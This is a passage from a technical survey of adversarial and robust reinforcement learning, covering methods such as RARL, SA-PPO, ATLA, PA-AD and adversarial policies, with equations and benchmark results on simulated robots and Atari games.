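For a pendulum close to upright, the equations are nearly linear, and H-infinity theory gives the exact solution. The learned controller and disturber almost converged to it, though Morimoto and Doya had started them from a controller that was already stable. They then turned to swinging the pendulum up from below, which has no such formula. After training on the 1 kg pendulum, the robust controller could also swing up the 3 kg one with thirty times the friction, the case worked out above. A standard controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum but could not swing up the heavier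 one. The demonstration was limited to a single small system with two state variables.

### The RARL algorithm

Pinto and colleagues scaled this up with neural networks. They wanted policies that would still work when moved from a simulator to a real robot, or from carpet to ice. They considered it infeasible to list everything that might differ, such as mass and friction, so instead of training on many combinations of these, they represented all the differences as extra forces, as the control engineers had.

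The robot being trained is the protagonist, with policy μ, and the agent that applies the forces is the adversary, with policy ν. Both observe the same state at every step and act at the same time. The simulator combines the two actions and produces the next state and a reward r, of which the protagonist receives r and the adversary −r. Their expected returns over an episode of T steps are

$$R^1(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a^1_t, a^2_t)\Big], \qquad R^2(\mu,\nu) = -R^1(\mu,\nu),$$

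and the goal is the pair of policies that solves

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu R^1(\mu,\nu).$$

This has the same min-max form as the objective for classifiers, but the inner search is for a policy that determines how to push the robot in every state it might reach, rather than for a separate change to each image.

An exact solution would require an equilibrium calculation at every step, as in minimax-Q. RARL alternates between the two players instead:

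1. Give both policies random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. The protagonist plays a batch of episodes against it and updates its policy to increase R¹. Repeat this a set number of times.
3. Freeze the protagonist. The adversary plays episodes and updates its policy to increase R², again a set number of times.
4. Return to step 2, and continue until training ends.

When one player's policy is held fixed, training the other is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that any standard algorithm can solve. Pinto and colleagues used TRPO for both players.

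The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist would otherwise overfit to it. If a fixed adversary always pushes the pole to the left just as the cart slows down, the protagonist can learn to lean the pole to the right at that moment, which protects it from this push but makes it fall more easily under any other. Goodfellow's group had regenerated their adversarial pictures for a similar reason, and Littman's Q-learner that trained only against random moves had shown how narrow the resulting skill can be. Random pushes also make it hard to find the push that would most upset a four-legged robot, as Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, because forces drawn from a fixed distribution take no account of what the robot is doing at the time.

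### The force limit in place of epsilon

In RARL, the role of ε falls to the points where the adversary may push and the largest force it may use. Pinto and colleagues chose the points separately for each of five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator:

| Task | Protagonist's controls | Adversary's forces |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | 1 force on the cart | 2 components, on the centre of the pole |
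| HalfCheetah (two legs and a torso) | 6 joints | 6 components, on the torso and both feet |
| Swimmer (three links in a thick fluid) | 2 joints | 3 components, on the centre of the body |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3 joints | 2 components, on the foot |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 6 joints | 4 components, on both feet |

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" targets the robot's weak points and lets the adversary act in ways the robot cannot, instead of limiting it to the robot's own joints. In principle, the adversary could change friction or mass in the middle of an episode.

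The force limit also determines how pessimistic the training is. Pinto and colleagues started from conditional value at risk, which is the average return over only the worst α per cent of possible environments. Estimating it directly means sampling many environments and discarding most of them. An adversary avoids this by steering the simulation towards bad outcomes, and the stronger it is, the worse the outcomes the policy trains on. With a limit of zero, RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. The connection to conditional value at risk is an intuition, since Pinto and colleagues did not work out which percentile a given force corresponds to.

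Like ε, the force limit can be too large. If the adversary can push hard enough to make the task impossible, the protagonist receives no useful reward and learns nothing. But a force limit is harder to interpret than ε because the effects of repeated pushes add up. A push of 1 newton on a 1 kg body for a fiftieth of a second changes its speed by 2 centimetres per second, and fifty such pushes in the same direction change it by 1 metre per second. Pinto and colleagues also did not publish their numerical limits, so readers cannot compare the strength of their adversaries across tasks as they could compare two attacks at 8/255.

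### What the experiments found

Training a walking robot is a matter of luck, and many runs never produce a stable gait. Pinto and colleagues therefore trained 50 policies per task from different random starting weights, both with RARL and with TRPO alone. Each run lasted 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. The best policy of each kind, tested without any disturbance, scored as follows:

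| Task | TRPO alone | RARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 | +7% |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 | +8% |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 | −1% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1% |

Pinto and colleagues write in their abstract that RARL outperforms the baseline even without an adversary. For the best policies, this is true on two of the five tasks. Averaged over all 50 policies, they report a gain on all four of the harder tasks, with much less variation between runs on the Hopper. Both can be true if adversarial training mainly improves runs that would otherwise have gone badly. Later work casts doubt on whether the gain holds in general. In 2023, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* compared RARL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer algorithm, on 15 MuJoCo problems. It found that RARL was more robust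 than plain SAC when conditions changed but performed worse when they did not, because the adversary's forces hindered learning.

In the first robustness test, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished protagonist and trained a new adversary against it, as Littman had done with the challengers. RARL's policies withstood these adversaries better than the baseline policies did. The test is demanding because each adversary is tailored to the policy it attacks, but it favours RARL, whose policies had trained against the same kind of forces.

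The second test is better evidence for the idea behind the method. It changed the mass of the robot's torso (or of the pole), the friction of the ground, or both. RARL's policies kept more of their reward over a wide range of values, while the baseline's scores fell sharply when friction changed. The adversary had only pushed during training and had never altered mass or friction, so resistance to pushes carried over to a different kind of change, as the control engineers' argument predicts.

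The adversary's behaviour on the Hopper suggests how a force can have the same effect as a change in friction. While the foot was on the ground, the adversary pulled it upwards, which reduced its grip as a more slippery floor would. Grip is the friction coefficient times the force pressing the foot down, so a foot pressing with 40 newtons on ground with a coefficient of 0.5 has 20 newtons of grip. An upward pull of 10 newtons reduces the grip to 15 newtons, the same as if the coefficient had dropped to 0.375.

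On the pendulum, the adversary had learned to plan. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel. The cart could easily have countered a push the other way by slowing down, but this push forced it to speed up, possibly off the end of its track.

RARL's baseline, however, trained with no disturbance at all. Without a comparison with random forces of the same size, it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the adversary's learning and how much from disturbance of any kind. Mandlekar's group had included such a control, and random disturbances helped about as much as adversarial ones against changes in mass and friction. All of RARL's tests also took place in simulation, although the aim was to prepare policies for real robots.

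Researchers nevertheless adopted RARL as the standard baseline, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still uses it as the classical one. Most of RARL's direct successors try to stop the two learners from destabilising each other.

### Adversaries that act through the agent's own actions

RARL requires a simulator that can apply forces at chosen points, and it does not guarantee that training will converge. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) addressed both problems by restricting the adversary to the agent's own controls, an option Pinto and colleagues had passed over. The method has two versions, and in each a single number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's budget.

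In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step, which resembles an occasional shove. In the noisy version, the machine always carries out a blend of the two actions, (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's. This resembles a constant resisting force, such as extra weight.

The two versions look alike but are different games. In the probabilistic version, the expected value of a step is

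$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,Q(s,\bar a).$$

The agent controls the first term and the adversary the second, so the agent's best action does not depend on what the adversary does at that step, and a fixed choice for each state is enough. In the noisy version the two actions interact. For example, suppose a car is heading for a post, with steering from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and α = 0.5. If the agent always steers left, the adversary steers right, the blend is 0, and the car hits the post. The adversary can cancel the agent's choice only half the time if the agent picks a side at random, so the best policy may have to be unpredictable, as in Littman's football.

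For the probabilistic version, Tessler and colleagues proved that an alternating procedure converges. The agent finds its best response to the current adversary, and the adversary then makes a one-step improvement against the resulting values. Each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium value by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.99 the distance halves within 69 rounds. The proof assumes exact calculation, so it does not apply with neural networks, and Tessler and colleagues call their practical algorithm a heuristic. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* later introduced a sample-based method for the same setting, and its 2023 analysis proves that the number of samples the method needs is of the lowest possible order.

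The practical algorithm extends DDPG, which trains a policy for continuous actions by following the gradient of a critic. The agent and the adversary share one critic, and the agent learns to raise its estimate while the adversary learns to lower it. The adversary therefore still learns from a gradient, but it is the gradient of a learned estimate of long-term return.

Tessler and colleagues did all their tuning on the Hopper task, with five runs per setting, and tested the finished policies without an adversary on body masses not seen in training. The probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse outside that range. The noisy version's performance varied erratically with small changes in its settings. They then used α = 0.1 on other MuJoCo tasks, where in most cases both versions beat ordinary DDPG, with and without disturbances. On the inverted pendulum, however,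 the probabilistic version did worse than DDPG. They suggest that an adversary at this α may be too strong for a task in which a single bad push can make the pole fall.

They also investigated why training with an adversary helps when no adversary is present. In one experiment, the agent collected experience undisturbed, and the adversary affected only the calculation of the updates. The noisy version kept nearly all its advantage, so its gain came from the training objective, which seems to act like the penalties that prevent overfitting in classifiers. The probabilistic version lost its advantage, so it depended on the adversary's interruptions during play, perhaps because they took the agent to states it would not otherwise have visited. In support of this, the probabilistic version beat DDPG even when the researchers removed the random noise that agents normally need for exploration.

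A single number α is easier to choose than a list of forces or a range of masses, but the adversary can only do what the agent's own motors could do. For example, it cannot use an external force to lift the Hopper's foot off the floor.

### Adversaries without a second learner

Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, kept RARL's aim but replaced its trained adversary with a search procedure. They trained a car to follow another car on a motorway, while the search controlled the leading car's starting position, speed and acceleration. It sampled many scenarios, kept those that came closest to a collision or to making the follower reverse, and sampled again around them. The leading car always started at a safe distance, so the task stayed solvable. In tests, the resulting policies broke the safety rules less often than policies trained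 with RARL or without an adversary. With a search, they also didn't have to design a reward for the adversary, which is difficult for traffic rules that concern a sequence of events. They first trained the follower without the adversary, because it learned more slowly when the adversary interfered too early.

The input gradient returned as well. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, computed how the protagonist's own critic responds to each number in the observation x, and took a step of length ε in the direction that lowers the expected return fastest:

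$$x' = x - \epsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x V(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x V(x) \rVert}.$$

They then changed the simulator to match x′, so that the agent was actually in the worse situation. They report that this improved robustness more than trained adversaries did, and took less computation. The method doesn't require training a second agent, but it does need a simulator whose state can be set at will and observations that correspond directly to that state, whereas RARL only needs an adversary that can push the agent.

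## Learning the worst-case false observations (2020 to the present)

RARL's adversary pushes the robot, whereas FGSM changes only what an agent observes, so their results are hard to compare. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), a threat model in which gradient and learned adversaries can be compared directly.

An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a set B(s) of states that the adversary may report when the true state is s. At each step the adversary ν, which knows s, reports some ŝ from B(s). The agent picks its action from π(a | ŝ), and the environment then transitions from the true state s. Shifting a car's GPS reading by five metres, for example, does not move the car. In most experiments B(s) contains every ŝ that differs from s by at most ε in the max norm.

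### Freezing the agent

Suppose the agent's policy no longer changes. Once the adversary has chosen a report, the probabilities of the agent's actions follow from the policy, and the probabilities of the next state follow from those actions:

$$\hat T(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, T(s' \mid s, a).$$

If an honest report makes the agent turn left with probability 0.9 and a false one makes it turn left with probability 0.2, the adversary is in effect choosing between two probability distributions over next states. The agent is then part of the adversary's environment. The adversary has states (the true ones), actions (the reports in B(s)), transition probabilities and a reward (the negative of the agent's), and none of these depend on earlier steps. It therefore faces an ordinary MDP, and the best adversary is that MDP's optimal policy.

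Standard results about MDPs now apply. A best adversary exists, and it needs neither memory nor randomness. The agent's expected return against it satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$V_\nu(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\nu(s')\big].$$

The adversary in the four-action example needed V_ν, which an ordinary critic could not provide. For a small problem, one can compute V_ν by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation, which multiplies the error by at most γ each time. For a larger problem, any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the adversary by trial and error.

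### Freezing the adversary

The agent's half of the problem is harder. In RARL, an agent facing a frozen adversary still has an ordinary MDP because it observes the true state. In an SA-MDP, different true states can lead to the same observation, so the agent's problem is partially observable, as Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021. Memory can help because an agent that remembers where it was and how it moved can notice when an observation doesn't fit.

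They tested this on the grid where the best adversary repeatedly steers an agent with no neural network into traps. A solver for partially observable problems searched for the best reply to that adversary and found a policy with eight internal memory states that earns almost the full reward for reaching the target. But the adversary was kept fixed during the search, so the result doesn't show that the new policy would do well against an adversary trained against it.

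### Why there may be no best policy

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is at least as good as every other from every starting state. In an SA-MDP such a policy may not exist. The proof by Zhang and colleagues uses three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in state 1, action 1 earns it in states 2 and 3, and the adversary may report any state as any other. With γ = 0.99, the returns under the worst attack are:

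| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewarded action for the reported state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| A coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the first row would earn 100 from every state without an attack. Under attack it earns nothing, because the adversary always reports a state that leads the policy to choose the wrong action for the true state. A policy that chooses its actions by tossing a coin doesn't use the reports, so false ones have no effect on it.

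A best policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as "always action 1" does, and at least 50 from state 1, as the coin does. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must take action 1 whatever the report, because otherwise the adversary could send the report that triggers action 2. But an agent that always takes action 1 earns nothing from state 1, so any policy has to give up reward from one state to earn more from another.

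Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would remove this difficulty. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) proved that even with unlimited memory, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. If the probabilities of the starting states are known, however, a best policy with memory exists, and they gave an algorithm that approximates it to any chosen accuracy.

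Memory doesn't always help the agent, since the adversary can use it too. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed, the agent's value was 0.25 when neither player had memory and 0 when both did. On a short version of the Atari game Freeway, with 12 decisions and two possible starting positions, memory on both sides helped the agent. Its value was 0.857 without an attack, 0.817 when both players had memory and about 0.759 when neither did. The algorithm is practical only for short games, because every two extra steps multiply its computing time by 20 to 30.

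### Smoothness regularisation

Since a best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues looked for a limit on how much an attack can cost. They proved that

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - V_\nu(s)\big] \;\le\; \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big),$$

where V_π is the return without an attack. The total variation distance D_TV is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of actions can differ between the two distributions. If false reports barely change the agent's behaviour, they cannot cost it much. The coin toss is the extreme case, with a distance of zero and no loss.

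The bound was useful in practice for suggesting a penalty, but it is very loose as a guarantee. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward, which is about 19,800 times that reward when γ is 0.99. Two returns can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward at that γ, so the bound is informative only if no false report shifts the action probabilities by more than about one percentage point.

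For PPO, they added a term to the training loss that is roughly

$$\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \lVert \mu(\hat s) - \mu(s) \rVert^2,$$

where μ is the policy's average action. This variant, SA-PPO, contains an inner maximisation over false observations much like the one for image classifiers, with the agent's own undisturbed action in place of the correct label. A plain gradient step from ŝ = s goes nowhere, because the difference is zero there and so is its slope. Zhang and colleagues therefore either added random noise to the gradient steps or computed an upper bound on the maximum by convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simpler limits on its output.

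"Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations" compared SA-PPO with training on observations falsified by a critic-guided gradient attack, using simulated Hopper, Walker2d and humanoid robots. On the one-legged Hopper, ordinary PPO scored 3168 without an attack and 733 under the worst of five attacks. An agent attacked during half of its training steps scored only 174, even without an attack. SA-PPO with convex relaxation scored 3704 without an attack and 1224 under the worst one.

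The same idea worked especially well on Atari games, where it resembles robust classification. With a budget of 1/255, the DQN version kept the maximum score of 21 in Pong under PGD attack. Convex relaxation also proved that no change within that budget to any frame in the Pong test games would alter the agent's move, which testing with attacks cannot prove, however strong they are. In Road Runner, this guarantee covered only 47.5% of the moves.

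### The learned attack on a standard agent

The penalty treats each state separately, so it does not deal with a route that runs too close to a trap. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues turned the theorem about the best adversary into an attack that looks for such weaknesses. The adversary is a neural network that receives the true state s and outputs a change Δ. The program clips s + Δ to the budget, passes it to the frozen agent, and gives the adversary the negative of the agent's reward. PPO trains the adversary from these rewards and does not need the agent's weights or gradients.

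They tested this on standard PPO agents, with the budget applied to normalised sensor readings:

| Task (number of inputs, ε) | No attack | Random noise | Critic-guided gradient | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11, 0.075) | 3167 | 2101 | 1464 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d (17, 0.05) | 4472 | 3007 | 3424 | 1336 | 1086 |
| HalfCheetah (17, 0.15) | 7117 | 5486 | 5761 | 489 | −660 |
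| Ant (111, 0.15) | 5687 | 5261 | 4934 | 268 | −872 |

Pattanaik's group had introduced the critic-guided attack, which did less damage than random noise on two of the tasks. Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, trains a new critic for the frozen agent and penalises the critic if a small change of action alters its estimate a lot. The attack then follows the critic's gradient. On Ant, a four-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, Robust Sarsa almost stopped the agent, while the learned adversary made it walk backwards.

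Robust Sarsa already combines gradients with a learned critic, but the critic estimates long-term return as if the attacks stopped after the current step. The learned adversary accounts for its own future attacks, which may explain its advantage. Some of the advantage may also come from extra tuning. For each agent, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings and reported the most damaging one, whereas they trained 30 critics for Robust Sarsa.

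### Alternating training with learned adversaries

Their training method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), uses this attack during training. The agent and the adversary take turns learning, as in RARL, but the adversary falsifies observations instead of applying forces. The agent plays a batch of episodes on falsified observations and updates its policy with PPO. The adversary then plays a batch against the frozen agent, choosing a false observation in each true state, and updates its own policy with PPO.

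The true states are available in the simulator during training, so the agent's critic could use them. Zhang and colleagues found that this made the agent worse, and they trained both its policy and its critic on the false observations. Because of the result about memory, they also tried an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

They trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one of median robustness, a fairer choice than the best run. These are its scores under the most damaging of six attacks, including the learned one:

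| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1259 | −886 | −513 |
| Critic-guided attacks | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness penalty alone) | 1076 | 2908 | 3028 | 2511 |
| ATLA without memory | 976 | 2213 | 2170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1224 | 3219 | 2485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 1772 | 3239 | 4806 | 3765 |

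Training on critic-guided attacks left the Hopper agent less robust than an agent trained with no defense. It still hopped well without an attack, scoring 2755, so such training does not always cause the collapse seen in the 2020 experiments. But training against a weak adversary did not prepare the agent for a strong one.

Training against a learned adversary alone did not give the best protection either. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory outperforms SA-PPO, which uses a smoothness penalty, on Hopper and Walker2d, but their own results show SA-PPO ahead on all four tasks. On Ant, SA-PPO scored 2511 and ATLA 33. ATLA overtook SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d only with memory.

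One likely reason is that Ant has 111 inputs. The adversary has to choose a change to each of them at every step and learn from a single reward whether the combination worked, while one backward pass through the agent's network gives a slope for every input. The smoothness penalty uses these slopes to search around every state the agent visits, whereas ATLA's adversary shows the agent only the false observations it has learned to choose. That adversary also gets just one update for each update of the agent, so the agent may never train against an adversary as strong as those that attack it after training.

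Strengthening the penalty never made SA-PPO perform as well as the combined method on Hopper, and at the highest setting the agent scored only 1436 without an attack. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of weakness. A network may react too sharply to small changes in its input, which the penalty corrects. The agent's behaviour may also leave no margin for error, which the agent discovers only by playing against an adversary that plans ahead.

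The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The combined method adds a learned adversary, memory and a penalty to ordinary PPO. The comparison doesn't include an agent with only the memory and the penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the 3765 on Ant is due to the adversary.

### A learned plan and a gradient step

An attacker can combine the strengths of both methods by using reinforcement learning to choose an action and gradients to force it. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) did this in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* with an attack called PA-AD. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides in which direction to push the agent's behaviour. An "actor", a gradient search that does not learn, then looks for the allowed observation that pushes the agent furthest in that direction. For a DQN, the director chooses an action and the actor tries to make the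 agent take it.

The director has far less to learn than ATLA's adversary, because an Atari agent receives 28,224 numbers at each step but has at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues proved that the best director, paired with an actor that always finds the furthest push, is as damaging as the best possible adversary. In practice, both the director and the actor fall short of this ideal.

They gave the director and ATLA's kind of adversary the same number of training steps against standard DQN agents. The gradient attack in this table is the one that Huang's group had used in 2017, which makes the agent's preferred action less likely:

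| Game (ε) | No attack | Gradient alone | Learning alone | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (0.0002) | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing (0.001) | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway (0.0003) | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Road Runner (0.0005) | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |

On images, an adversary that relied on learning alone was almost harmless, and the simple gradient attack of 2017 was more effective in all of these games. An attack that combined learning with gradients was more effective than either. In Pong, the combined attack made the agent lose every point with changes of about a twentieth of one brightness level.

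On the simulated robots, PA-AD reduced the standard Ant agent's score to −2580, compared with −872 for the purely learned attack. It also did more damage on Hopper and Walker2d, but less on HalfCheetah (−356 against −660). Unlike the learned attack, PA-AD needs the agent's gradients every time its actor acts, as Schott and colleagues point out, but a trainer who owns the agent has them anyway.

PA-AD also overturned some of the earlier results on robust training. The best ATLA agent on Ant, which had kept 3765 under the attacks of its own paper, kept 220 under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues then replaced ATLA's adversary with PA-AD during training and called the result PA-ATLA. Under the PA-AD attack, the agents scored:

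| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 856 | 1042 | 2512 | −1296 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 1232 | 1224 | 2576 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 2521 | 2248 | 3840 | 2986 |

The PA-ATLA agents had trained against the attack used in this test, so some advantage was to be expected. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent scored 1529 under the older learned attack, compared with 2521 under PA-AD. Its lowest score was still higher than the ATLA agent's.

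### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training a second agent takes many extra episodes. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoided this by estimating the worst-case return directly. Their method, WocaR-RL, first computes which actions a false observation could provoke in a given state. It does this with the same kind of bounds on the network's output that SA-PPO uses. A second critic then learns the value of each action on the assumption that the adversary will force the worst available action at every later step. Its training target is

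$$r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{adv}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', a'),$$

where A_adv(s′) is the set of actions the adversary could provoke in the next state.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1, and the next state offers three actions that this critic values at 60, 50 and 10. If the bounds show that no false observation can cause the third action, the target with γ = 0.99 is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the bounds are too loose to rule it out, the target falls to 10.9, even if no real attack could cause that action. Loose bounds therefore make the estimate too pessimistic, whereas a poorly trained adversary makes an agent look safer than it is.

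The policy learns to choose actions with high estimated values from both critics. WocaR-RL also applies a smoothness penalty, which it weights more heavily in states where the best and worst actions differ most in value. Lin's group had used a similar gap to decide when to attack.

The second critic can learn from episodes that the agent has already played. WocaR-RL needed half as many training steps as the ATLA methods on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and three quarters as many on Ant. Liang and colleagues report that its worst-case score on Walker2d was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's. In the Atari game Bank Heist, with a budget of 3/255, WocaR-RL scored 1214 under PGD, only slightly more than the DQN version of SA-PPO, which scored 1176. Under PA-AD, WocaR-RL scored 754 and the SA-PPO variant 489, so the two methods differed mainly when the attacker could plan.

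Liang and colleagues also compared how the robust walkers moved. The PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, while their own agent lowered its body. They suggest that the hopping is a sign of overfitting to one attacker. An odd gait is weak evidence of overfitting, but PA-ATLA's lower score on Hopper under the older learned attack also supports their explanation.

### Later methods and conflicting retests

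Two newer papers, *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), try to make adversarial training more efficient by learning from stored experience. The 2025 paper uses a virtual adversary instead of a second agent that plays its own episodes. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) introduces two methods, A2B and A3B, and reports the best results to date against attackers that do not plan ahead.

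The methods are hard to rank because the same method scores very differently from one paper to the next. Under PA-AD on Walker2d, the WocaR-RL agent scored 3895 in the 2024 paper on counterfactual error but 1064 in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025). On Ant, SA-PPO scored −1296 in the tests of Sun and colleagues but 2355 in the 2025 paper. Robust training and the training of learned attackers both give variable results, so a high score may mean only that the attacker's training went badly.

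The 2025 retest also shows why one attack is not enough. The lowest scores of these agents came from different attacks:

| Agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO on Walker2d | 4875 | 2775 | 3356 | 997 |
| RADIAL-PPO on Walker2d | 2531 | 1239 | 426 | 1353 |
| WocaR-RL on Hopper | 3629 | 1171 | 1452 | 2124 |

RADIAL-PPO is another method that trains with bounds on the network's output. For WocaR-RL on Hopper, the gradient attack with a learned critic did the most damage of the three attacks and PA-AD the least, although PA-AD is the strongest in theory. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the same scores for SA-PPO on Walker2d, with a standard deviation of 1152 around the 997. The two sets of scores probably match because they come from one experiment, in which case they do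 not confirm each other.

Researchers also continue to study smoothness penalties. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives new bounds for them, and *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) extends such bounds to policies with some of their weights removed.

Shared software may make future comparisons more reliable. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, includes ATLA with the smoothness penalty and lists that method's settings for six tasks. The adversary gets one update per block of training on the five tasks with short lists of inputs, and four on the sixth, a car-racing game with image inputs and a budget of 8/255.

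The budget can also be questioned, because a max-norm limit allows the same error in every normalised reading, even though a robot's joint sensors may be far more accurate than its estimate of speed. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) proposes testing agents with limits that differ from one input to another.

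## Adversaries that act as opponents, from simulated wrestlers to Go (2019–2024)

In an SA-MDP the adversary can alter every number the agent observes, but few real attackers have that power. A pedestrian, for example, can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to its camera image. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied adversaries that can influence what the victim observes only through their own actions. The adversary is another player in the victim's environment and can make only the moves that any player can make, so it is limited by the rules of the game instead of by ε.

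### Training against a frozen victim

Gleave and colleagues modelled the contest as a two-player Markov game in which the victim's policy never changes. The adversary therefore faces an ordinary MDP, as with the frozen agent in an SA-MDP, and can learn to solve it without the victim's weights or gradients. The researchers consider a frozen victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

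The victims were simulated robots that another group had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps, against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

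In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a two-legged runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games, and the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over untouched. Adversarial goalkeepers in a penalty shoot-out never stood up either, and they beat most kickers more often than normal goalkeepers did.

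In sumo wrestling, a player who falls loses, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less often than the best normal opponents did.

To test whether odd behavior alone was enough to disrupt these robots, the researchers also tried an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. In some penalty shoot-outs they won 30% to 50% of games, so part of the adversary's success there may not have required skill.

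### The masking test

To find out how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the victim. They replaced the opponent's position in the victim's observations with a fixed value, a typical starting position, and changed nothing else. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker's win rates were:

| Runner | Normal blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Observes its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot observe its opponent | 78% | 1% |

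When the runner could not see the adversary, it won 99% of games. A runner that cannot see a normal blocker does worse, because it runs into the blocker more often. The adversary's body was just as much of an obstacle when hidden, so its earlier success must have come from what the runner observed. Its posture had confused the runner, much as FGSM's edits to an input confuse a classifier.

Measurements inside the victims' networks support this explanation. The researchers fitted a statistical model to a victim's activations during games against a normal opponent. The victim's activations were less probable under this model when it played the adversary than when it played an opponent that moved randomly.

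They also suspected that victims are easier to confuse when the adversary controls more of their observations. In sumo, the opponent's joint positions make up 15 of a four-legged robot's inputs and 24 of a humanoid's, and adversaries did much worse against the four-legged robots. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which could also explain the difference.

### Retraining the runner

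Gleave and colleagues then continued training the runner against its adversary, whose win rate fell from about 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner trained against a random mix of both opponents kept most of that skill, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

The researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner up, whereas the first adversary had won without contact. The researchers took this as a sign that retraining had protected the runner against confusion and forced its opponent to interfere physically. They hoped that repeating the process with a growing pool of adversaries would protect against more attacks, but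 they tried only one round.

### Adversaries that observe the victim's network

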